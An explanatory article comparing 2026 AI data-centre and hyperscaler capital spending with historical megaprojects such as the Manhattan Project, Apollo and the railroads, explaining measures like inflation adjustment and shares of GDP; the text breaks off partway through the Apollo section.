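# AI training and infrastructure spending compared with historical megaprojects and national output

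## What does it mean to compare AI spending with a megaproject?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) train and run their models in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips. Building these centres has become one of the biggest uses of private money. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $777 billion for 2026, up from $154 billion in 2023. To convey the scale, writers compare such sums with megaprojects, undertakings large enough to take a measurable part of a country's output. The usual choices are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon, and the Interstate Highway System. Some writers go back further, to the railroads of the nineteenth century.

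Comparisons of AI spending with megaprojects give widely different results. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, which can be correctly converted to either $36 billion or $290 billion in today's money. Most of the disagreement comes from what people count and what they divide it by.

### The terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. The official US definition, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reprints in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, covers what labour and property located in the United States produce, so a chip factory in Taiwan adds to Taiwan's GDP, whoever buys the chips. To calculate GDP, statisticians add up consumer spending, private investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports.

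The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes GDP every quarter at an annual rate, which is what GDP would total if the quarter's pace of activity lasted a year (BEA, *Visual Essay*, 2026). The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was $33.01 trillion, according to Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a copy of the official series. On 25 November, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the quarter's growth in current dollars from 5.6% to 6.2%, which implies GDP of about $33.06 trillion. All the calculations that follow round this to $33 trillion, so one percent of US GDP is $330 billion.

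Capital expenditure (capex) is a firm's spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. It excludes researchers' salaries and electricity bills. Some companies include finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, and some don't. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* therefore uses the companies' financial filings rather than the figures executives announce on earnings calls. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts five: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

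Investment, the economy-wide counterpart of capex, is all the new buildings, equipment and software that a country adds. A government outlay is money a government pays out for any purpose. The Manhattan Project's $2 billion paid for factories, but also for wages and running costs. The Marshall Plan, American aid to Europe after the war, was a government outlay that included hardly any investment at home. Comparing a government's outlay with a firm's capex therefore makes the older project look larger, because only the government's total includes payroll.

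A training run is the computation that produces one AI model from data, and a cluster is a set of AI chips linked to work on one job. A cluster can cost several times as much as a training run on it. *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares the two costs for OpenAI's GPT-4 in its June 2024 chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. The often-quoted $100 million cost of training GPT-4 is roughly what renting the chips for a few months would have cost. But nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and the developer also needs it for experiments, failed runs and other models. Public estimates put the GPT-4 cluster at about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. At $1 per chip per hour for two to three years, they would cost roughly $500 million, five times the training figure.

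An AI campus is a single site with its data-centre buildings, chips and power supply. Its size is usually measured by the power it can draw, in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. The largest campuses go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database that draws on satellite images and permits. The AI buildout is all investment in data centres, computing equipment and power for AI.

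### Four ways to state a project's size

The most familiar method is to adjust for inflation by multiplying the original cost by the rise in a price index since then. In *Just how much are we spending on AI*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz uses consumer prices to convert the Manhattan Project's $2 billion into $36 billion in 2025 dollars, a factor of 18.

That answers a narrow question, namely what the same money would buy in ordinary goods. It gives little idea of how large the project was for the country that paid for it. In 1945 US GDP was about $228 billion, so the project's whole cost equalled about 0.9% of one year's output. The same share of $33 trillion is about $290 billion, eight times the price-adjusted figure. The reason is growth:

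$$\frac{\text{GDP in 2026}}{\text{GDP in 1945}} \approx 145 \approx \underbrace{18}_{\text{prices}} \times \underbrace{8}_{\text{real output}}$$

A price index adjusts only for the 18-fold rise in prices since 1945. It leaves out the eightfold growth in real output, which came from the population more than doubling and output per person more than tripling. A $36 billion project today would therefore take a much smaller share of national output than a 1945 project with the same inflation-adjusted cost.

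The gap between price-adjusted and GDP-share figures widens with a project's age. Officer and Williamson's *Explaining the Measures of Worth* uses the example of the Empire State Building, which cost $41 million in 1931. In 2011 terms that is $507 million by the GDP deflator (a price index covering everything the economy produces), $606 million by consumer prices, and $8.09 billion as an equal share of GDP. The GDP-share figure is sixteen times the deflator figure. In MeasuringWorth's *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth*, they recommend the deflator for estimating what the materials would cost now and the share of GDP for showing how important the project was to the country. Comparisons of AI with Apollo or the Manhattan Project are nearly always about importance, so the share of GDP is the better default.

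A project's spending can be measured by its peak-year share of GDP, its average share of GDP, or its cumulative cost. The peak-year share is spending in the most expensive year divided by that year's GDP. Situational Awareness gives 0.4% for the Manhattan Project, equivalent to about $130 billion in a single year today. The average share is each year's spending divided by that year's GDP, averaged over the project's life. If the Manhattan Project's $2 billion is spread evenly over 1942 to 1945, the average is roughly 0.25%, or about $80 billion a year today. This average depends heavily on the dates chosen, and including 1946 lowers it to 0.19%. Cumulative cost is all the money spent over the project's life. It doesn't measure how quickly the money was spent, so a thirty-year project can have a huge total without taking a large share of GDP in any one year.

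| Measure | Manhattan Project | Equivalent now |
|---|---|---|
| Price-adjusted dollars | $2 billion × 18 | $36 billion in all |
| Peak-year share | 0.4% of GDP | $130 billion in one year |
| Average share, 1942–45 | 0.25% of GDP | $80 billion a year for four years |
| Cumulative cost, over 1945 GDP | 0.9% of GDP | $290 billion in all |

(Four years at $80 billion come to more than $290 billion because the economy of 1942 was a good deal smaller than that of 1945.)

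A project's peak-year share of GDP is easy to confuse with its total cost as a share of one year's GDP. Tunguz labels 0.9% as the Manhattan Project's peak-year share, but that figure is the project's entire $2 billion cost divided by 1945 GDP. Aschenbrenner's peak-year figure is 0.4%, less than half as large, and the two can differ this much even if both writers have the budget right.

### How the comparison entered the AI debate

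Aschenbrenner's essay did much to put these precedents into circulation. It argued that total AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3% of US GDP, and that this would be dramatic but not unprecedented. Situational Awareness offered these reference points, with dollar equivalents at the GDP of the time:

- The Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year.
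- Telecom companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars between 1996 and 2001.
- Private investment in British railways from 1841 to 1850 added up to about 40% of British GDP, equivalent to some $11 trillion over a decade in the United States.
- The green transition is absorbing "many trillions".
- China has invested more than 40% of its GDP every year for two decades.
- In the First World War Britain, France and Germany each borrowed over 100% of GDP, and the United States over 20%. In the Second, Britain and Japan borrowed over 100% and the United States over 60%.

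The list shows that countries have moved very large sums quickly, but it doesn't rank AI against anything because almost every line uses a different measure. The bomb and Apollo appear as peak-year shares, and telecoms as cumulative dollars. The British 40% is ten years of spending divided by one year's GDP, so the yearly figure is nearer 4%. China's 40% covers every kind of investment, including housing and roads, and war borrowing isn't investment. The essay's forecast of $500 billion in worldwide AI investment for 2026 has been too low so far. The hyperscalers' capex alone is well above that, even if not all of it goes to AI.

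In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. The phrase was vague, so Epoch AI tried to define it by three features: the US government starts the project, the project pools private computing resources, and investment in computing reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at its peak.

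In 2025 attention moved to private booms such as the railroads. Willison (2025) quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that, as a share of GDP, AI data-centre capex was around 20% of the railroads' peak and rising quickly.

In April 2026 the researcher Fin Moorhouse published a chart comparing hyperscalers' cumulative spending with that of famous American megaprojects, in inflation-adjusted dollars. The user nowflux posted it to the forum Hacker News under the title *Hyperscalers have already outspent most famous US megaprojects*. A commenter there linked to a version shared by the investor Paul Graham that measured spending as a share of GDP, and said it made AI "a little less dramatic". In that version, railroad spending peaked at around 9% of GDP, far above AI spending.

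That result comes from the same budgets, measured differently. Measuring spending as a share of national output leaves recent spending roughly where it was and makes every older project look larger, especially the oldest, because the economy has grown most since they were built. Using yearly figures instead of totals also removes the advantage of projects that ran for decades. The first chart fairly showed how much the hyperscalers had spent at constant prices, but many people read it as a measure of how much of the country's effort the construction took, and it was a poor guide to that.

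### What a share of GDP leaves out

The 9% figure for the railroads is less reliable than the twentieth-century figures. Official annual GDP figures for the United States start in 1929, and the measure spread around the world only after the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). US figures for years before 1929 are reconstructions. One participant in the nowflux thread, who had looked for support for the high railroad figures and found much lower ones, suspected that people now have a motive to pick the largest because it makes the data centres look precedented. That is a guess from a forum comment, but the estimates do differ enough to allow such a choice. Price indexes don't solve the problem, because *Defining Measures of Worth*, from MeasuringWorth, warns that they also become less reliable over longer spans.

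AI infrastructure also wears out sooner than railways. Kedrosky himself cautions, in the passage Willison quotes, that "we aren't building century-long infrastructure". If railway track lasts fifty years, $100 billion of it wears out at $2 billion a year, while $100 billion of chips that last six years wears out at nearly $17 billion a year. The gap is smaller for a whole data centre, because Situational Awareness estimates that close to half of data-centre capex goes on things other than chips. If that half lasts thirty years, $100 billion of data-centre spending wears out at about $10 billion a year, still five times the figure for track. An equal share of GDP therefore buys much less lasting capital when it is spent on AI, and maintaining that capital means spending again soon.

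Comparing shares of GDP also hides the difference between public and private spending. Congress funded Apollo without needing it to earn revenue, while the hyperscalers' shareholders and lenders expect a return within years rather than decades. This difference affects how long the spending can last more than how large it is. A government can keep funding a project that loses money as long as it has the votes, but private spending depends on investors continuing to expect profits. In this respect, AI is more like the railroads, which were mostly private ventures, than like any of the government projects.

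AI spending can equal 2% of GDP without making up 2% of what the country produces, because some of it buys imports. Suppose a firm buys $100 billion of servers and $60 billion of that goes to foreign manufacturers. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $60 billion, so GDP gains only $40 billion, but the ratio of spending to GDP still counts the full $100 billion. The economist James Hamilton wrote in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment was very strong in the third quarter of 2026, but so much of it went on imported goods that its net contribution to GDP was more modest. The hyperscalers also build data centres abroad, and their reported capex covers every country they build in, so dividing it by American GDP overstates how much they are building in the United States.

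## How much is being spent on AI, and which figure should be compared?

AI spending in 2026 is a few billion dollars if it means one training run, and about $1 trillion if it means all the data centres and chips that companies are buying for AI worldwide. A developer's yearly computing bill, the price of a single data-centre campus and the hyperscalers' capital spending fall between these two figures. The largest figure is about 300 times the smallest, so choosing the wrong one distorts a comparison more than any choice of price index.

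### From one training run to the whole buildout

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so outsiders have to estimate it from the price of computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives enough data to do this for OpenAI, which had 0.6 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Media reports put its 2025 cloud bill at $16 billion. If capacity averaged 1.25 GW over the year, OpenAI paid about $13 billion per gigawatt for the year, and a three-month run using one gigawatt would cost about $3 billion. Chip rental prices rose by around 30% in early 2026, which would raise the cost to $4 billion, or 0.01% of US GDP. One gigawatt is a high assumption, since it is more than half of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. The estimate could still be wrong by a factor of three, but even $12 billion would be less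 than 0.04% of GDP.

A developer's yearly computing bill is much larger, partly because it includes the cost of answering users' requests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That is 0.15% of GDP. Anthropic's bill was reportedly about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second. A full year at the second-quarter pace would be $24 billion, or 0.07% of GDP, but the total is probably higher because the company has been adding capacity quickly. One of its contracts, for data centres belonging to Elon Musk's xAI, is worth up to $15 billion a year.

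Both companies rent most of their chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud firms. The cloud firms' capex already includes those chips, so adding the companies' rental bills to it counts the same chips twice.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a single site costs about $41 billion per gigawatt, including the building, power supply and chips. For a one-gigawatt site, that is 0.12% of one year's GDP, or about 0.06% a year if a company builds it over two years.

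Most headlines use the hyperscalers' capex. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. The top of that range was $5 billion higher in July, but Microsoft has since cut its forecast because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts Oracle's capex at about $65 billion, which brings the total for the five companies to roughly $800 billion, or 2.4% of US GDP.

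Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's capex in the third quarter was $78.7 billion, of which its cloud division spent $51.1 billion. The other third went to the rest of the business, which includes warehouses and delivery.

Investment can also be counted by what is installed in the United States, rather than by company. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts American investment in data centres, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. This is close to the hyperscalers' $800 billion only by coincidence, because the two totals cover quite different things.

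Epoch AI expects worldwide AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a similar figure from the market research firm TrendForce, $957 billion for nine cloud companies, including the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* uses an International Monetary Fund (IMF) projection that puts world GDP for 2026 at about $123.6 trillion, so $1 trillion is 0.8% of it. The IMF made that projection in October 2025, and its figure for American GDP, $31.8 trillion, was too low. If its figures for other countries were also too low, the true share is slightly smaller.

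| What is counted | Amount in 2026 | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| One very large training run | $3–4 billion | 0.01% |
| Anthropic's computing bill, at its second-quarter pace | $24 billion a year | 0.07% |
| A 1 GW campus, total cost | $41 billion | 0.12% |
| OpenAI's computing bill | $50 billion | 0.15% |
| Five hyperscalers' capex, worldwide | $800 billion | 2.4% |
| US data centres, computers and communications equipment | $840 billion a year | 2.5% |
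| All AI capex, worldwide | $1 trillion a year | 3.0% (0.8% of world GDP) |

### Why the published shares run from 0.8% to 3.6%

The lowest of the well-known estimates comes from Epoch AI. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, puts AI investment at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. National accounts have no line for AI, so Epoch AI had to assemble the figure from three parts:

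$$\text{AI share} = \left(\frac{\text{computers}}{\text{GDP}} - \text{trend}\right) + \frac{\text{data-centre construction}}{\text{GDP}} + \frac{\text{networking}}{\text{GDP}}$$

The official series for computer spending includes office laptops as well as AI servers. Epoch AI therefore extends the 2015 to 2022 trend in this spending as a share of GDP to the present and attributes all spending above that trend to AI. It then adds all spending on data-centre construction, which the Census Bureau surveys each month.

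Spending on networking is harder to estimate because the official series for communications equipment combines data-centre switches with phone and office networks. Epoch AI infers a market of about $36 billion a year from the sales of one manufacturer, Arista, and its 19% share of the world market for the most common type of data-centre switch. It then assumes that 70% of this is in the United States, which gives about $25 billion, or less than 0.1% of GDP. Even a large error in this estimate would therefore barely change the total.

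Epoch AI has published two figures for spending on all computing infrastructure, including non-AI infrastructure. Juniewicz's article gives 1.5% of GDP, and the summary in Epoch AI's research index gives 1.4%. The article's figure is better to use because it equals the 0.7% average for 2015–2022 plus the 0.8% for AI. The 1.4% may be due to rounding.

Computer spending since mid-2023 has closely followed American imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers, which is good evidence that most of the above-trend spending is on AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, warns that above-trend estimates may become less reliable over time, as changes unrelated to AI push computer spending away from its earlier trend. The estimates could be too high or too low. For example, if companies have put off buying ordinary computers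 to pay for AI servers, the true AI share is higher than Epoch AI's figure.

Furman also measures spending against the 2015–2022 trend, and gets 1.3% of GDP for the third quarter of 2026. This estimate includes all communications equipment, but most of the difference from 0.8% probably comes from two more quarters of growth. Fitzgerald's totals imply that the four largest companies' capex rose 58%, from about $133 billion in the first quarter to $210 billion in the third. If AI investment in the United States grew as fast, it would have risen from 0.8% of GDP to about 1.2%. Furman expects his measure to reach 1.6% by the end of the year.

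The 2.5% figure is the same measure with the trend included. Subtracting 1.3% leaves 1.2% of GDP, which is what Americans would have spent on computing and communications equipment anyway. Epoch AI's equivalent is only 0.7%, presumably because it leaves out phone and office networks.

Wachter and Wachter's 2.4% is close to Furman's 2.5% but doesn't confirm it. They add up the five hyperscalers' capex for 2026, $755 billion based on company filings and management forecasts, and divide it by US GDP. The total includes data centres outside the US, in places such as Ireland and Malaysia, and Amazon's delivery network. It leaves out xAI and smaller AI-focused cloud firms such as CoreWeave, which together spent $38 billion in 2025. The five companies also report capex slightly differently. Oracle's financial year ends in May and Microsoft's in June, and Meta includes some lease payments that Amazon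 and Alphabet omit.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that they divide worldwide spending by American GDP and that the ratio is approximate. Their assumed GDP of about $31.5 trillion for 2026 has also turned out too low. GDP had already reached an annual rate of $31.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions*. Replacing their figure with $33 trillion lowers the share only from 2.4% to 2.3%.

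The location of the spending makes a much bigger difference. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 70% of the hyperscalers' capex is in the United States. That is $560 billion of the $800 billion, or 1.7% of US GDP. Dividing the worldwide total by US GDP gives 2.4%, which overstates the American share by about two-fifths. Subtracting the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022, before the boom, leaves $645 billion worldwide and about $450 billion in the United States. The US amount is 1.4% of GDP, which is close to Furman's above-trend figure, so the company accounts and the national accounts agree fairly well when they cover the same spending.

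Many careful writers compare companies' global spending with US GDP alone. Phillips Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe $670 billion of company spending as about 2% of US GDP. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, makes the same comparison for the first quarter but warns that there is "much less than meets the eye". The research firm TS Lombard avoids the mismatch by estimating the US share of spending. It expects over 80% of $800 billion in global spending to be in the United States, according to Roeloffs (2026), in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*. That is at least $640 billion, or 1.9% of US GDP.

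Hyperscalers' capex can also understate the buildout. Soto and colleagues point out that hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres that other companies build, and this investment doesn't appear in the hyperscalers' own capex. The national accounts include a building regardless of who owns it. As leasing grows, the company figures will become a less accurate measure of the buildout, even when they are allocated correctly by country.

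| Estimate | Share of US GDP | Period | What the numerator covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 0.8% | First quarter of 2026 | AI-related computers, data centres and networking in the US |
| Furman, above trend | 1.3% | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers, communications equipment and data centres in the US, beyond the 2015–2022 trend |
| Furman, total | 2.5% | Late 2026 | The same categories in full |
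| Wachter and Wachter | 2.4% | 2026 | Five companies' capex worldwide, for all purposes |
| Wachter and Wachter | 3.4% | 2027 | The same, forecast |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 3.63% | Average for 2025–2032 | Projected US data centres, with their chips and power supply |

### From the cost of a gigawatt to $10.3 trillion

Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.63% is a projection that starts from a model 200-megawatt campus. Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the power, which leaves about 167 megawatts for computing. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips draws roughly 142 kilowatts, so the campus can power about 1,170 racks. At around $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, and other equipment brings the computing total to $5.6 billion. The building adds $2.2 billion and additional power infrastructure $0.4 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

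The next step is to estimate how many gigawatts the country will build. Van Nieuwerburgh expects 183 GW to be complete by the end of 2032. At $41 billion each, they cost $7.5 trillion. Companies will also have spent money by then on another 118 GW that they finish later, and this has to account for the rest of the $10.3 trillion:

$$\underbrace{183 \times 41}_{\approx\, 7{,}500} \;+\; \underbrace{0.58 \times 118 \times 41}_{\approx\, 2{,}800} \;\approx\; 10{,}300 \text{ billion dollars}$$

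The 0.58 is inferred from the total. It means that, at a constant price per gigawatt, companies would have paid nearly three-fifths of the cost of the unfinished sites by the end of 2032. Spread over the eight years from 2025 to 2032, $10.3 trillion is about $1.29 trillion a year, or 3.9% of 2026 GDP. The average share over the period is lower, at 3.63%, because GDP will grow.

Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft put the share at 2.8%. It used the same $41 billion per gigawatt, but multiplied it by 200 GW of announced and planned capacity to get $8.2 trillion, and assumed that GDP would grow by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. The September draft counts fewer gigawatts as complete by 2032, which by itself would have lowered the share to about 2.6%. Including the 118 GW of later projects more than accounts for the increase. This correction is sensible, because money spent on a half-built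 data centre is still investment, but the higher share is not evidence that the boom sped up between March and September.

The projection also requires much more spending than has occurred so far. Even if American AI investment was 1.3% of GDP in 2025 and 2.5% in 2026, which are both high estimates, it would have to average 4.2% from 2027 to 2032 to bring the eight-year average up to 3.63%. The March draft put existing American data-centre capacity at about 50 GW, with another 36 GW under construction, so the country would have to build more than three times its current stock in a few years. Much of the 183 GW is still only planned.

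On the other hand, $41 billion buys only the first set of chips. Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally last six years, so a data centre that opened in 2025 would need to replace them around 2031. If those replacements are not included in the $10.3 trillion, spending could reach the projected level with fewer new sites.

### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

The largest companies have so far given few figures for their 2027 budgets. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for five companies, based on each one's contracts, leases and revenue plans. Their $250 billion estimate for Microsoft, for example, is based on leases that the company has signed but that haven't yet begun.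 The value of these leases grew from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026.

Their published share for 2027, 3.4%, has the same two problems as their 2026 share. Spending of $1.09 trillion is 3.3% of $33 trillion, and if 70% of that spending is in the United States, the domestic part is 2.3%.

TrendForce forecasts that capital spending by its nine companies will rise 60% to over $1.5 trillion in 2027. It had earlier forecast a 50% rise. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the increase to higher component prices, which have raised the average price of a rack. A 60% larger budget will therefore buy less than 60% more equipment.

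A sudden stop in AI spending in 2027 looks unlikely because companies have already committed to so much. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that hadn't started and other obligations. These would be expensive to get out of, but they cover several years and include energy and inventory, so they can't be read as a capex forecast.

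Forecasts diverge more widely after 2027. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects the industry's infrastructure spending to reach "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" (quoted in Wachter and Wachter). Two trillion dollars would be 6% of current US GDP, or 1.6% of world GDP.

Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue for long, because AI companies can outgrow the world's supply of AI chips only until they use nearly all of it. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing triples. OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15–20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, so they can still grow faster than the total. If they start from 20% and continue at these rates, they will use about 40% in two and a half years and 80% in five.

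For total computing power to grow fourfold a year, capex would then have to more than double annually, even though chips keep delivering more computing per dollar. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would exceed $4 trillion in 2029, or more than 12% of today's US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't predict when capex will plateau, but notes that level spending would still add many chips each year, so AI could keep improving after capex stops growing.

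Cash is a nearer limit. The four largest companies had $62 billion left after capex in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in during the third quarter. Further growth in spending has to come from higher revenue, borrowing or outside investors. However, Epoch AI concluded in August 2026, after a case study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

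Furman's simulation of the wider economy includes one case in which above-trend investment levels off at the 1.6% of GDP expected for the end of 2026, and another in which it rises by half a percent of GDP a year, to about 2.6% at the end of 2028. Furman chose these cases as illustrations, not predictions, but both fall short of Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, which requires spending to average 4.2% of GDP from 2027. Adding back the 1.2% of ordinary spending brings the total to only 2.8% in the level case and 3.8% in the rising one.

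### Matching the figure to the comparison

The Manhattan Project and Apollo were each a single programme with one customer and one main aim. The closest equivalent in AI is one developer's yearly computing bill. OpenAI's $50 billion bill is 0.15% of GDP, about three-fifths of the Manhattan Project's average share of 0.25%. The match is imperfect because part of OpenAI's bill goes on serving paying customers, and the Manhattan Project's budget also paid for wages.

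Comparing the hyperscalers' $800 billion with the Manhattan Project means comparing a whole industry, which has no common aim, with a single project. The five developers with the most computing power, including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other work that has little to do with building the most advanced AI.

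The total cost of a data-center campus is best compared with the total cost of another large industrial site. The cost of a final training run is the least suitable figure for any of these comparisons. At $3–4 billion, it is about 1% of the Manhattan Project's GDP-adjusted $290 billion, but the project's budget included the factories, while the cost of a run covers only a few months' use of the chips.

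The railroads, electrification and the telecom boom should be compared with the American buildout, wherever its owners have their headquarters. Furman's 1.3%, rising to 1.6% by the end of 2026, is the best current estimate of the part due to AI. The 2.5% is fairer when the historical figure includes an industry's routine investment as well as its expansion, as an estimate of all telecom spending in the 1990s would. Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.63% can be compared with another boom's multiyear average, as long as the reader knows that three-quarters of the period it covers is still to come. The companies' worldwide capex should be measured against world GDP, of which all AI investment is still less than 1%.

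## How large were the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Interstate highways?

None of these three projects cost much more than half a percent of US GDP in its most expensive year. Furman estimates that US AI investment above the pre-boom trend was 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, already more than twice the peak share of any of the three. Several widely shared tables give the projects much larger shares, usually because the writer has used the cost of something broader, such as all of NASA or every road in the country, and labeled it with the project's name.

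The yearly shares below use BEA's GDP for each calendar year, in current dollars.

### The Manhattan Project

The historians Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson published the bomb project's monthly accounts in their history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Stan Norris, another historian of the project, copied them into a comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). They give these yearly totals:

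| Year | Spending | GDP | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | $16 million | $166 billion | 0.01% |
| 1943 | $345 million | $203 billion | 0.17% |
| 1944 | $939 million | $224 billion | 0.42% |
| 1945 | $610 million | $228 billion | 0.27% |
| 1946 | $281 million | $228 billion | 0.12% |
| Total | $2,191 million | | 0.99% of one year's GDP |

The peak-year share is therefore 0.42% of GDP, which would be nearly $140 billion in today's economy. A 2009 Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, also puts the share at 0.4%. A note to its table gives the peak year as 1946, which must be a mistake, because spending that year was only 0.12% of GDP.

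The Manhattan Project averaged 0.22% of GDP over 1942–45, or 0.20% with 1946 included. Spreading $2 billion evenly over the four war years gives a higher share, 0.25%, because the project spent hardly any of the money in 1942, when GDP was lowest.

The accounts also confirm that the 0.9% in Tunguz's table is the whole project's cost divided by one year's GDP. The project spent $610 million in 1945. Its most expensive month was August 1944, at $111 million, and a full year at that rate would have been only 0.6% of GDP. Tunguz's figure of $36 billion in 2025 dollars is likewise the whole project's cost, presented as a single year's spending. At his conversion rate, the peak year cost about $17 billion.

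Estimates of the Manhattan Project's total cost vary much less than estimates of its share of national output. The Brookings Institution's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, part of a study of nuclear weapons spending edited by Stephen Schwartz, gives $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945. Spending in 1946 accounts for nearly all of the difference between that figure and the higher total of $2.19 billion. Brookings leaves out the Army Air Forces' costs of modifying B-29 bombers and training their crews, but these came to $76 million in 1996 dollars, less than half a percent of the project's total in the same dollars.

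#### How the money grew and where it went

The first estimate for the bomb was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By the end of 1942, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime science, were recommending a programme of $400 million, according to Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*. The final cost was more than five times the $400 million figure and fifteen times the first estimate.

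Spending rose fast once the Army took over. Monthly spending grew 34-fold in a year, from $2 million in January 1943 to $69 million in January 1944. In 1944 the Army spent about $15 million every six days, as much as the government had put into nuclear fission research between 1939 and 1941. Employment peaked in June 1944 at 125,310 people, which Wellerstein puts at about 0.2% of the labour force. Because turnover was high, far more people worked on the bomb at some point, perhaps half a million by August 1945. The construction crews at Hanford, in Washington state, lost a fifth of their workers in an average month.

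Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) calculates that about 80% of the budget went on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs. Nobody knew which method of separating it would work on a large scale, so the Army built huge plants for two of them at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. K-25, which forced uranium gas through porous barriers, cost $512 million, and Y-12, which used magnets, cost $478 million. Hanford, which made plutonium, cost another $390 million.

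Hewlett and Anderson also divided the costs into "plant", which made up 73%, and "operations". They didn't define the terms, but Wellerstein guesses that plant means construction and large one-off purchases. Plant is therefore the part of the bomb budget that best matches company capex. If the split was the same in 1944 as over the whole project, spending on plant peaked at about 0.3% of GDP. The true figure for 1944 could be somewhat higher or lower, since building peaked early that year and operations then took over.

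Spending peaked before anyone knew whether the factories would work. In the summer of 1944, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, K-25 still lacked suitable barriers, Y-12 kept having operating problems, and Hanford was short of usable uranium fuel.

#### Who paid, and why it stopped

The Manhattan Project had no public budget. President Roosevelt approved it on the advice of Vannevar Bush and James Conant, apparently without consulting anyone else, and funded it through secret channels. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check", although they knew almost nothing about the project.

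The war made the Manhattan Project possible, as did the fear, at first, that Germany would get a bomb sooner. The project's cost was also small by wartime standards, at less than 1% of the about $300 billion the United States spent on the war. The B-29 bomber programme cost more, at about $3 billion.

Japan surrendered in August 1945, and by November monthly spending had fallen to $24 million, less than a quarter of the peak. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants in January 1947, and the country kept paying for nuclear weapons through the Commission after the project ended.

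### Apollo

There is no single accepted cost for Apollo. At least four totals are in circulation, and a much larger one covers the whole of NASA:

| What the total covers | Cost, 1960–1973 |
|---|---|
| NASA's older yearly table | $19.4 billion |
| Direct costs: spacecraft, rockets and mission operations | $20.6 billion |
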